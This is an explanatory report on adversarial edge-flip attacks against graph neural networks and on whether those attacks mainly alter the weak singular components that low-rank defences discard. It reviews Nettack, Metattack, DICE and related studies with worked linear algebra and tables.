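# Adversarial edge changes and the weak singular components of graphs: evidence, explanation and use in defence

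## What are a graph's singular components, and what does an edge attack change?

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. Papers and their citations form a graph, as do the members of a social network and their friendships. In node classification, a common machine-learning task on graphs, a few nodes have known labels, such as the topic of a paper, and a model has to infer the labels of the rest. Graph neural networks do this by combining each node's own features with those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours improves accuracy, but it also lets an attacker change the predicted label of one node, or lower accuracy over the whole graph, by adding or deleting a few well-chosen edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to high-credit customers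 to evade a credit-scoring model.

In 2020, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues reported in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* that one well-known attack of this kind mostly alters the small singular values of the graph's matrix and leaves the large ones almost intact. They built a defence that discards the small ones. Understanding that claim requires some linear algebra, knowledge of a particular classifier, and a precise account of what the attacker may do.

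### The matrix and the classifier

An n-by-n table A, called the adjacency matrix, represents a graph with n nodes, where $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes i and j, and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. The graphs here are simple, which means that edges have no direction and no node links to itself, so A is symmetric and its diagonal is all zeros. A second table, X, has one row of features per node. In a citation graph, each row typically records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in a paper.

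The classifier at the centre of this literature is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their two-layer version computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

First, the matrix $W^{(0)}$ of learned weights turns each node's features into a shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each node's list with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second set of weights, $W^{(1)}$, and a second round of averaging produce one score per class, which the softmax turns into probabilities. Training adjusts both sets of weights to fit the labelled nodes. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers in seven fields, Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled papers per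 field for training.

The matrix $\hat{A}$ is A with a link added from every node to itself and each entry then divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges, here including the new self-link. Findings about A may not carry over to $\hat{A}$. The formula applies $\hat{A}$ twice, so the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it, and an attacker can change the prediction without altering the node itself.

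The two-layer GCN is old by the standards of machine learning, but *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) still describes it as the most commonly used variant. The test graphs have not changed much either. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gives the sizes of four that are used often, counting only the largest connected piece of each. The last column is calculated from those counts.

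| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Average degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML (citations) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 5.7 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 2,110 | 3,757 | 6 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs (political blogs) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | 27.4 |
| PubMed (citations) | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 4.5 |

### Singular components

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any real matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

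$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_n u_n v_n^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n \ge 0.$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The left singular vectors $u_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the right singular vectors $v_i$. A singular component is one singular value together with its two vectors. Each $u_i v_i^\top$ is an n-by-n matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and $\sigma_i$ is its weight in A.

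Keeping the first r terms and dropping the others gives the rank-r approximation $A_r$, also known as the truncated SVD. The Eckart–Young theorem states that no other matrix of rank r comes closer to A:

$$\|A - A_r\|_F \le \|A - B\|_F \quad \text{for every matrix } B \text{ of rank } r.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the error on the left equals $\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}$. The theorem guarantees that $A_r$ is the best rank-$r$ approximation to $A$ in this norm, but the norm weights all entries equally, so $A_r$ may still lose edges that a classifier needs.

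An eigenvector of A is a vector v that A only stretches or flips, so that $Av = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. When A is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) also uses this identity in its proofs. The left and right singular vectors are both v if $\lambda$ is positive, and one of them is −v if $\lambda$ is negative.

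A simple graph with at least one edge always has negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of A add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which are all zero. If the graph has an edge, the eigenvalues cannot all be zero, so some must be positive and others negative. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly calls A "symmetric and positive semi-definite", which would mean that it has no negative eigenvalues, and treats singular values and eigenvalues as interchangeable on that ground. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) makes the same claim about $\hat{A}$, but this is also false in general. For three nodes in a row, the eigenvalues of $\hat{A}$ are 1, 1/2 and −1/6.

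### Two cliques and a bridge

A small graph shows what the components describe. It consists of two four-node cliques (groups in which every pair of nodes is joined) connected by a single edge, the bridge, so it has eight nodes and 13 edges. Within each clique, the three nodes that do not touch the bridge are interchangeable, and the two cliques mirror each other, so the eigenvalues are easy to find by hand. A vector with opposite values on two interchangeable nodes and zeros elsewhere has eigenvalue −1, and there are four linearly independent vectors of this kind. The remaining eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda - 1 = 0$ if the vector takes the same values on both cliques, and $\lambda^2 - \lambda - 5 = 0$ if it takes opposite values.

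| Singular value | Eigenvalue | Shape of the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.30 | 3.30 | Positive everywhere: 0.43 on the two bridge nodes, 0.33 on the others |
| 2.79 | 2.79 | Positive on one clique, negative on the other |
| 1.79 | −1.79 | Large on the two bridge nodes with opposite signs (±0.64), small elsewhere (±0.17) |
| 1.00, four times | −1.00 | Contrasts among the three interchangeable nodes of a clique |
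| 0.30 | −0.30 | Each bridge node against the rest of its own clique |

The first two singular vectors describe the group structure, and the signs of the second vector's entries are enough to sort the nodes into their cliques. The remaining vectors describe local structure, namely which nodes the bridge connects and how a node differs from its immediate neighbours.

Rebuilding the graph from its two leading components preserves the cliques better than the bridge between them. Pairs inside a clique, whose true entry is 1, come out at 0.74 or 0.76, and unconnected pairs in different cliques come out between −0.03 and 0.15. The bridge, whose true entry is also 1, comes out at only 0.36. The third component adds 0.74 to that entry, and the last one subtracts 0.10. The two leading components account for 72% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of its squared singular values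 (18.7 of 26). The diagonal, which is zero in A, fills with values of 0.74 and 0.84 because the leading components represent each node as linked to itself as well as to the rest of its clique.

The same graph shows why the sign error matters. When the components are sorted by absolute value, the third is the one for −1.79, which describes the bridge. Someone who believes that A has no negative eigenvalues and sorts by signed value would put −0.30 third, and so would keep the graph's weakest component and drop the one for −1.79.

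The eight-node example also shows how an added edge can change the singular values. Without the bridge, they are 3 and 3, followed by six ones. Adding the bridge changes the two largest values by 0.30 and 0.21, and two of the ones by more, 0.79 and 0.70. An example this small can't prove anything about real networks, which have many more components and where each edge is a far smaller share of the total.

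Like the two-clique graph, many real networks have communities. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) argue in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* that these communities, and the small number of factors that influence who connects to whom, make many real networks naturally low-rank. This is best read as a claim about approximate rank, because the two-clique graph has two obvious communities but none of its eight singular values is zero, so its exact rank is eight.

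### What the attacker may change

An edge flip adds an edge that was absent or deletes one that was present. As a matrix, flipping the pair (i, j) gives

$$A' = A + s\,(e_i e_j^\top + e_j e_i^\top),$$

where $e_i$ is the column vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and s is +1 for an addition and −1 for a deletion. Exactly two entries of A change, one on each side of the diagonal. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write a whole attack at once as $A' = A + C \circ S$. The symmetric matrix S has a 1 for each pair that the attacker flips, C has +1 for each absent edge and −1 for each existing one, and the circle stands for multiplication entry by entry.

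The budget Δ caps the number of flips, so A' may differ from A in at most 2Δ entries. For attacks on a whole graph, the budget is usually a share of the edges. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows 399 flips, chosen from about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. For an attack on a single node, the natural basis for the budget is that node's degree. Entezari and colleagues use the degree plus two, and Mujkanovic and colleagues use the degree itself.

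A budget is meant to keep the attack unnoticeable, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) thought it was not, because nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, so they also required the degree distribution to stay nearly the same. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this requirement. They object that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many, with no clear relation to the labels, and point out that enforcing it had hardly weakened earlier attacks.

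Attacks also differ in timing. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from A'. In an evasion attack, the model learns from the clean A, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, because every candidate flip also changes the weights that training will produce. Zügner and colleagues nevertheless regard it as the realistic case for node classification, where the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training and the model has to be retrained on the changed graph.

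Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack, which some papers call local, aims to change the predicted label of one chosen node. It is a direct attack if the attacker may change that node's own edges, and an influencer attack if the attacker may manipulate only other nodes. A global attack, also called untargeted, aims to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes.

The attacker's knowledge also matters, especially for judging defences. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the flips against an undefended model and reuses them on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the defence from the start. As Mujkanovic and colleagues stress, any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is.

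### Four attacks

Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack that uses a simplified GCN without the ReLU step. It rates each permitted flip by how far it raises the score of the most likely wrong class relative to that of the correct class, makes the flip with the highest rating, and repeats until the budget runs out. A statistical test rules out flips that would visibly shift the degree distribution. Nettack can also alter node features.

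Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure. It trains a simplified GCN step by step, then differentiates back through those steps to estimate how each flip would change the loss after training. It makes the flip it estimates to be most damaging among those that pass Nettack's degree test, then repeats the process.

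The projected-gradient topology attack of Xu and colleagues optimises all flips together instead of choosing them one at a time. It lets every entry of S take any value between 0 and 1, updates the entries using the gradient of the attack loss, and after each step projects the result to the nearest point within the budget. It then uses the final values as probabilities to draw several random sets of flips, and keeps the most harmful set within the budget. The basic version attacks a model with fixed weights, and a second version alternates between changing the graph and retraining the model.

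DICE, short for "Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally", is much simpler. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* to help a group escape community-detection software. Members cut some ties among themselves and form new ones with outsiders. Researchers studying graph classifiers have adapted it into a baseline that randomly deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes, using the true labels but no gradients.

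DICE is a useful comparison because it isolates the effect of mixing the classes. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments on Cora-ML with a budget of 5%, DICE raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 18.0%, while the strongest version of Metattack raised it to 24.5% without access to every true label, which DICE had. Joining nodes of different classes therefore explains only part of the damage, and much of the rest comes from the choice of which of those nodes to join.

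These attacks date from 2016 to 2019 and are still standard test cases. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) uses Nettack and Metattack, Mafi and colleagues compare their method with Nettack, and *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses DICE as its baseline.

### "High-rank" and "high-frequency"

The terminology for small singular values can confuse newcomers. Entezari and colleagues call the components with small singular values "high-rank" because they come late in a list that starts with the largest value. "Rank" here means position in the list, whereas in "rank-r approximation" it means the number of components a matrix needs. Nettack is therefore a "high-rank attack" in the first sense, even though the matrix of a single edge flip has a low rank of two in the second.

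Mujkanovic and colleagues refer instead to the "high-frequency" part of the spectrum, a term from signal processing that already has another meaning on graphs. Kipf and Welling define frequency through the graph Laplacian, which is the identity matrix minus a normalised adjacency matrix. Under this definition, the highest frequencies correspond to the most negative eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix, which can be large in absolute value. For example, in a graph whose edges all run between two groups of nodes, the highest-frequency vector has a singular value as large as the leading one.

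In this report, leading components are those with the largest singular values, and weak components are those with the smallest. The choice of r sets the cutoff between them. Spectral asymmetry is the observation that edge attacks change the weak components much more than the leading ones.

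## Which attacks leave the leading components mostly intact?

Most of the evidence for spectral asymmetry consists of plots of singular values and counts of rank on a few small graphs. Papers often cite it for more than it shows, because they run four claims together:

- The small singular values change more than the large ones.
- The rank of the matrix, which is the number of its nonzero singular values, goes up.
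- The leading singular vectors keep their directions, so the groups of nodes they describe stay recognisable.
- Most of the perturbation's energy lies in the weak components. The perturbation is the difference $E = A' - A$, and its energy is $\|E\|_F^2$, which equals twice the number of flips.

### How the claims come apart

The two-clique graph is small enough to check all four by hand. The clean graph is the two cliques without the bridge, and the attack adds the bridge. The bridge changes two of the small singular values more than it changes the two leading ones. The rank stays at eight. The bridge tilts the plane of the two leading singular vectors by about 7 degrees, so those vectors stay mostly intact.

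The energy takes a little more work. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the two leading vectors, and let $Q = I - P$ project onto everything else. Then

$$E = PEP + (PEQ + QEP) + QEQ,$$

and the energies of these parts add up to the energy of E. In this graph, P replaces each node's value with the average over its clique. PEP therefore smears the new edge evenly over the 16 pairs of nodes that lie in different cliques, and keeps only 1/16 of the energy. QEQ, which lies entirely in the weak components, has 9/16. The remaining 6/16 is in the mixed terms, which link leading components to weak ones and are what tilts the leading vectors. Anyone who places "most" of an attack in the weak components has to state how they count that mixed part.

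An attack can also change a graph without changing any of its singular values. Suppose the bridge is restored and an attacker swaps one ordinary node from each clique, removing each node's three edges and connecting it to the three remaining nodes in the other clique. This takes 12 flips and produces the original graph with two node labels swapped, so the rank and all eight singular values are unchanged even though two nodes have switched communities.

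A general inequality, due to Hoffman and Wielandt, covers both examples:

$$\sum_i \left(\sigma_i(A') - \sigma_i(A)\right)^2 \le \|E\|_F^2.$$

In the swap, the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is 24. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the inequality to set how far its training method should shift singular values. The inequality also limits the shift that a real attack can cause. On a graph with 2,485 nodes, 253 flips have an energy of 506, so the root-mean-square shift of a singular value is at most 0.45.

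### Nettack

Because Nettack changes the edges of very few nodes, Entezari and colleagues expected its effect on the spectrum to be small compared with that of the graph's regular structure, and to appear among the small singular values. To check this, they ran a single attack on one target node and plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after on a semi-logarithmic scale. The large values were close, and the differences were mainly among the small ones. They report the same pattern after several attacks, and in the feature matrix too.

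This comparison covers the singular values but not the vectors, and the perturbation is very small. A target with four neighbours allows six flips, and on CiteSeer, which has 3,757 edges, six flips have 0.16% of the energy of the matrix. Almost any six flips would leave the largest singular values looking the same on a plot of the whole spectrum. The comparison includes only the clean and attacked graphs. A curve for six random flips would have shown how much of the pattern is due to Nettack.

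Whether small singular values change more than large ones also depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or relative terms. If every singular value rises by 0.1, a value of 10 grows by 1% and a value of 0.1 doubles. On a logarithmic axis, the same shift would look large for the small values and almost disappear for the large ones.

The original paper broadened its own finding about Nettack, and a later paper repeated the broader version. In the original analysis, the spectra differ "mainly" at the small singular values, but the abstract states that "only" the weak components are affected, and the conclusion extends this from Nettack to unnoticeable attacks on graphs in general. *SEA* (2025), which introduces a spectral edge attack, cites this work for the observation that adversarial attacks mainly affect high-rank properties, without mentioning that the observation was about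 Nettack. Mafi and colleagues describe low-rank defences as exploiting the "spectral concentration" of clean graphs, but this claim concerns graphs before any attack and needs separate evidence.

### Metattack and the edge-removal test

A global attack makes hundreds of flips, so it is a harder test. In the paper that introduced the defence Pro-GNN, Jin and colleagues compared a graph before and after Metattack. They reported that the singular values grew, the rank rose quickly with the attack budget, and the attacker's edges contributed more to the rank than the original edges did. They attribute this to Metattack's tendency to link nodes from different communities.

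None of these findings quite shows the asymmetry that Entezari and colleagues described. Finding that the singular values grew does not show which grew most, and the penalty in Jin and colleagues' defence shrinks every singular value, large or small. Mujkanovic and colleagues nevertheless cite the Pro-GNN paper as showing that global attacks mainly affect the weak singular components.

Part of the growth also comes from having more edges. The squared singular values of an adjacency matrix add up to twice the number of edges, so any attack that adds more edges than it deletes must increase that sum. On Cora, Metattack with a 5% budget raises the number of edges from 5,069 to 5,268, and the sum of squares from 10,138 to 10,536. Harmless new citations would increase the sum by the same amount per edge. The edge count does not determine how the increase is divided between large and small singular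 values.

The edge-removal test is more informative because it compares two kinds of edge in the same graph. Jin and colleagues started from the attacked graph and removed either edges that Metattack had added or original edges. The rank fell faster when they removed the added ones. They conclude that a penalty on rank should push a model to drop adversarial edges before normal ones. The test supports this for Metattack, but it doesn't show whether the faster fall is specific to edges chosen by an attacker. The normal edges belong to a real network with communities and shared neighbours, so removing any added edge that doesn't fit that structure, even a random one, might have the same effect. A third curve, for the removal of randomly added edges, would test this.

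Two later papers locate the growth more precisely. Liu and colleagues define the graph subspace energy as the sum of the singular values between two chosen positions in the list:

$$\mathrm{GSE}(A, \beta_1, \beta_2) = \sum_{i=\lceil \beta_1 n \rceil}^{\lfloor \beta_2 n \rfloor} \sigma_i(A).$$

With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of all singular values. On Cora, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, a normalised version of this sum rose steadily with Metattack's budget. Two evasion attacks, PRBCD and LRBCD, produced a similar upward shift on Cora and CiteSeer, within a limited range of singular values. PRBCD is a version of the projected-gradient attack that works on a random block of node pairs at each step, so it can handle large graphs. LRBCD adds local constraints to PRBCD.

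In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Metattack comparison on the same three graphs. The rank rose on all of them, and the singular values rose "especially in the middle segments". This fits the asymmetry if "weak" means every component after the first few dozen, as it does for a defence that keeps 10 or 50 components out of more than 2,000. It does not fit the idea that an attack changes the smallest singular values most.

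### What happens to the rank

The 2020 review by Jin and colleagues has the most complete set of ranks. They ran Metattack, the topology attack of Xu and colleagues, and DICE on three graphs. The first is a version of Cora with 5,069 edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues list 2,485 nodes for their graph, which has the same number of edges. CiteSeer has 2,110 nodes and PolBlogs has 1,222. The percentages in the table are budgets, and the last column gives the number of edges added and deleted at a budget of 5%.

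| Graph | Attack | Clean rank | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Added / deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | Metattack | 2,192 | 2,263 | 2,278 | 2,300 | 2,305 | 2,321 | 226 / 27 |
| Cora | Topology attack | 2,192 | 2,292 | 2,369 | 2,417 | 2,442 | 2,456 | 255 / 0 |
| Cora | DICE | 2,192 | 2,208 | 2,241 | 2,256 | 2,262 | 2,271 | 125 / 128 |
| CiteSeer | Metattack | 1,778 | 1,850 | 1,874 | 1,890 | 1,902 | 1,888 | 181 / 2 |
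| CiteSeer | Topology attack | 1,778 | 1,914 | 2,003 | 2,058 | 2,077 | 2,087 | 185 / 0 |
| CiteSeer | DICE | 1,798 | 1,829 | 1,843 | 1,858 | 1,872 | 1,871 | 91 / 92 |
| PolBlogs | Metattack | 1,060 | 1,133 | 1,170 | 1,193 | 1,193 | 1,197 | 732 / 103 |
| PolBlogs | Topology attack | 1,060 | 1,213 | 1,220 | 1,221 | 1,221 | 1,221 | 716 / 96 |
| PolBlogs | DICE | 1,060 | 1,151 | 1,191 | 1,206 | 1,214 | 1,216 | 420 / 415 |

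The review gives two different clean ranks for CiteSeer, 1,778 and 1,798, although the graph has the same number of edges in both places. At least one must be wrong, so DICE at 5% raises the rank of that graph by either 31 or 51.

The clean graphs have high rank, at 88% of the maximum for Cora, 84% for CiteSeer and 87% for PolBlogs. This leaves little room for an attack to raise the rank, only 293 on Cora, and on PolBlogs the topology attack achieves nearly all of the possible increase at the smallest budget. The claim that real graphs are low-rank must therefore refer to approximate rank. Counting nonzero singular values cannot test that claim, because a value that rises from 0 to 0.001 adds as much to the count as one that rises from 0 to 1.

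DICE, which flips edges without optimisation, also raises the rank on all three graphs, and on PolBlogs it raises the rank more than Metattack does at every budget. A rise in rank is therefore not evidence that an attack was optimised. The rank probably rises partly because nodes with exactly the same neighbours have identical rows, and nearly any new edge at one of them makes its row different. However, DICE always adds edges between classes, so these results do not show whether edges placed without regard to the labels would have the same effect.

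Attacks are hard to compare because they mix additions and deletions in different proportions. On Cora and CiteSeer, the topology attack deletes no edges at any budget. Metattack's deletions grow from 11% of its flips at a 5% budget to 23% at 25% on Cora, and reach 40% on PolBlogs. DICE splits its flips about evenly. At a 5% budget on Cora, the topology attack, which adds the most edges, raises the rank by 100, Metattack raises it by 71, and DICE, which adds the fewest, raises it by 16. Some of the difference between DICE and the other two may therefore come from the number of additions rather than from the choice of edges.

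DICE also makes changes in the singular values easier to interpret, because it keeps the number of edges almost constant. At 5% on Cora, the graph loses three edges overall, so the sum of squared singular values falls slightly, from 10,138 to 10,132. At least 16 singular values that were zero are now positive, so others must have shrunk. The general growth that Jin and colleagues saw under Metattack therefore does not occur under all edge attacks.

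The increase in rank also does not track how much an attack reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of an undefended GCN on each attacked graph. On Cora at a 25% budget, the topology attack raised the rank about twice as much as Metattack did, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 62.5% under the topology attack and to 38.4% under Metattack. On PolBlogs at 5%, DICE raised the rank by 91 and left accuracy at 89.9%, while Metattack raised the rank by 73 and cut accuracy to 73.9%.

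### Attacks that also change the large singular values

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Mujkanovic and colleagues, who compared spectra before and after global attacks with a 7.5% budget, about 380 flips on the 5,069-edge graph. For evasion, they attacked the undefended GCN with the projected-gradient attack and FGA, which computes a single gradient and flips the edges it ranks highest. For poisoning, they used Metattack and their own variant, Meta-PGD, which applies projected gradient descent to Metattack's gradients. They averaged the results within each group and plotted both the spectra and their differences from the clean spectrum.

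They found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can also change the large singular values, and they take this as a reason to doubt defences that dampen the small ones. Their statement that effective attacks "may" lie at the large end rules out a general law, but many attacks could still behave as Entezari and colleagues described. Because the results are averaged within each group of attacks, they also don't show which attack was responsible.

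These results conflict with the earlier plots partly because the spectra were plotted differently. A modest absolute shift in a large singular value is hard to see when two full spectra are overlaid, but visible when their difference is plotted. Adding an edge to a connected graph always raises its largest singular value, so some shift there is unavoidable. The attacks also had different constraints. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited only the number of flips, whereas Nettack and the original Metattack also had to preserve the degree distribution, which may prevent them from choosing flips that would alter the leading components more.

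Measurements of eigenvector centrality also suggest that Metattack and Nettack do not work only in parts of the graph that the leading component barely covers. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares ten structural measures between the edges that attacks perturb and the original edges, using Metattack at a 10% budget and Nettack with four flips. Eigenvector centrality, which is a node's entry in the leading eigenvector, was markedly higher for the perturbed edges. However, the comparison does not give the change in the largest singular value, and a few very central nodes can raise an average.

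### Singular vectors and larger graphs

Set side by side, the comparisons on undefended models cover less than the general claim needs.

| Study | Attacks | Singular values | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entezari and colleagues | Nettack | Small ones differ most | – |
| Jin and colleagues (Pro-GNN) | Metattack | They grow | Rises |
| Jin and colleagues (review) | Metattack, topology attack, DICE | – | Rises |
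| Mujkanovic and colleagues | FGA, projected gradient, Metattack, Meta-PGD | Large ones can change too | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Metattack, PRBCD, LRBCD | A limited range grows | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Metattack | They grow, most in the middle | Rises |

None of these comparisons measured how the singular vectors changed or how the perturbation's energy was split between leading and weak components. A defence that rebuilds the graph from its leading components relies on the vectors at least as much as on the values. If the leading vectors have rotated, the rebuilt graph retains the attack's effects even if the singular values have barely changed.

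All the spectra also come from small graphs, with fewer than 3,000 nodes. Liu and colleagues tested their training method on PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, and on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles with 10,311, but they show singular values only for the small citation graphs. A single machine can fully decompose even PubMed's adjacency matrix, which takes about 3 gigabytes when every entry is stored.

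The closest thing to a measurement of the vectors comes from work on graph foundation models, single pretrained models meant to serve many different graphs. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) studied one called OpenGraph, which describes each node by its entries in the leading singular vectors. Using a normalised adjacency matrix rather than A itself, they measured how far the leading subspace (the space the leading vectors span) rotates per edge flipped.

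Whether an attack left the leading components mostly intact depended heavily on where the cutoff falls. If the last singular value kept is nearly equal to the first one dropped, a small change to the graph can swap their directions. Within a single graph, the gap at the cutoff was negatively correlated with the rotation per flip (−0.69), and cutoffs with almost no gap allowed 5 to 15 times more rotation. Across different graphs the correlation disappeared (+0.03), which Kumar and Mishra attributed to confounding. A claim that the leading vectors survive is therefore incomplete without r, the number of vectors kept. The same attack can leave the first 10 vectors almost unchanged and badly rotate the space spanned by the first 50, or the reverse.

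They also tested OpenGraph on graphs altered by ordinary attacks, using flips computed against a GCN. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that OpenGraph lost at a 10% budget.

| Graph | Metattack | Projected gradient | Random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 17.6% | 12.8% | 7.9% |
| Cora | 15.9% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| PubMed | – | 48.3% | −0.8% |

OpenGraph's accuracy losses do not show whether these attacks rotate the leading singular vectors or barely change them. On the two small graphs, OpenGraph lost two to three times as much accuracy to Metattack as to random flips, and on PubMed it lost nearly half its accuracy to the projected-gradient attack and none to random flips. These losses would suggest that the attacks changed the leading subspace if OpenGraph used nothing else. But after computing its singular vectors, OpenGraph smooths them by multiplying by powers of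 the full attacked matrix, so the weak components can also affect its output. Kumar and Mishra also found that for models of this type the damage does not concentrate in the leading subspace.

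## Why does flipping a few edges mostly change the weak components?

Flipping a few edges mostly changes the weak singular components, in large part because of arithmetic that applies to any small, scattered change to a graph, whether or not an attacker chose it. We can use the same arithmetic to work out when this pattern fails.

### The effect of one flip on the singular values

Flipping the pair (i, j) adds $E = s\,(e_i e_j^\top + e_j e_i^\top)$ to A. Multiplying a vector by E swaps its i-th and j-th entries, multiplies both by the sign s, and sets the others to zero. E therefore has two nonzero eigenvalues, 1 and −1, and two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1, so its spectral norm $\|E\|_2$, the largest singular value, is 1.

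Weyl's inequality turns this into a limit on how far any singular value of A can move:

$$|\sigma_k(A+E) - \sigma_k(A)| \le \|E\|_2 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

By Weyl's inequality, flipping one edge changes any singular value by at most 1, whether the component is leading or weak. A singular value of 12 can therefore change by at most about 8%, while a singular value of 0 can rise to 1. For example, suppose nodes a and b have exactly the same neighbours and no edge between them. The vector $e_a - e_b$ then has eigenvalue 0, and joining a to b changes that eigenvalue to −1, the largest possible shift.

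With more flips, the limit depends on how the attacker arranges them. On Cora, a 5% budget allows 253 flips. Their energy is the same in any arrangement, but their spectral norm varies greatly.

| Arrangement of 253 added edges | Spectral norm |
| --- | --- |
| No two share a node | 1 |
| All at one node | 15.9 |
| Every pair among 23 nodes | 22 |

Weyl's inequality gives only a ceiling. For a small perturbation, the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ with unit eigenvector $v_k$ moves by approximately

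$$v_k^\top E\, v_k = 2s\, v_k(i)\, v_k(j).$$

Young and Porter (2024), in *Dynamical importance and network perturbations*, compared this estimate with the true change in the largest eigenvalue on four kinds of 200-node random graph. The estimate was very accurate on three of them, including one with two communities, but noticeably less accurate on a ring-like graph. It always underestimated the rise from an added edge and overestimated the fall from a removed one, because the largest eigenvalue is the maximum of $x^\top A' x$ over all unit vectors x. The old eigenvector achieves the estimated value, so the true eigenvalue can't be lower.

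In the two-clique graph, the formula predicts that adding a bridge between the separate cliques will shift the two leading eigenvalues by +0.25 and −0.25. The true shifts are +0.30 and −0.21.

The squared entries of a unit vector average 1/n, so on a graph of 2,485 nodes a typical shift is around 2/n, or 0.0008. But that average holds for weak eigenvectors as well as leading ones, so the first-order formula alone does not explain the asymmetry. The next term in the expansion is more informative:

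$$\sum_{l \ne k} \frac{(v_l^\top E\, v_k)^2}{\lambda_k - \lambda_l}.$$

The second-order term is small when $\lambda_k$ lies far from the other eigenvalues that E connects it to. In the two-clique graph, it adds about 0.05 to both leading eigenvalues, which brings the estimates to +0.30 and −0.20. Weak eigenvalues are much closer together. On a graph of 2,485 nodes with r = 10, the other 2,475 eigenvalues all lie between $-\sigma_{11}$ and $\sigma_{11}$. If $\sigma_{11}$ were 8, their average spacing would be under 0.01. A flip of norm 1 is far larger than such gaps, so the expansion breaks down and the flip can rearrange many weak eigenvectors.

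Sparse graphs also have many weak eigenvectors that involve only a few nodes, such as $e_a - e_b$. Böttcher, Porter and Fortunato (2026), in *Graph energy as a measure of community detectability in networks*, note that the spectra of sparse networks typically have a pronounced peak at zero and further peaks from small tree-like subgraphs. Flipping an edge at one of the few nodes in such an eigenvector can move its eigenvalue by a large fraction of 1.

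### How far the leading vectors can turn

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the leading vectors can turn. Let Θ be the largest angle between the space spanned by the r leading eigenvectors of A and the corresponding space for A + E. In the form used in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), the theorem gives

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{2\,\|E\|_2}{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}.$$

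The denominator is the spectral gap at the cutoff, with eigenvalues ordered by signed value. If the leading components include large negative eigenvalues, the weak eigenvalues fill an interval around zero, and the same argument gives the bound with $\sigma_r - \sigma_{r+1}$ in the denominator. For one flip, the bound is then 2 divided by the gap, so it gives no information when the gap is 2 or less.

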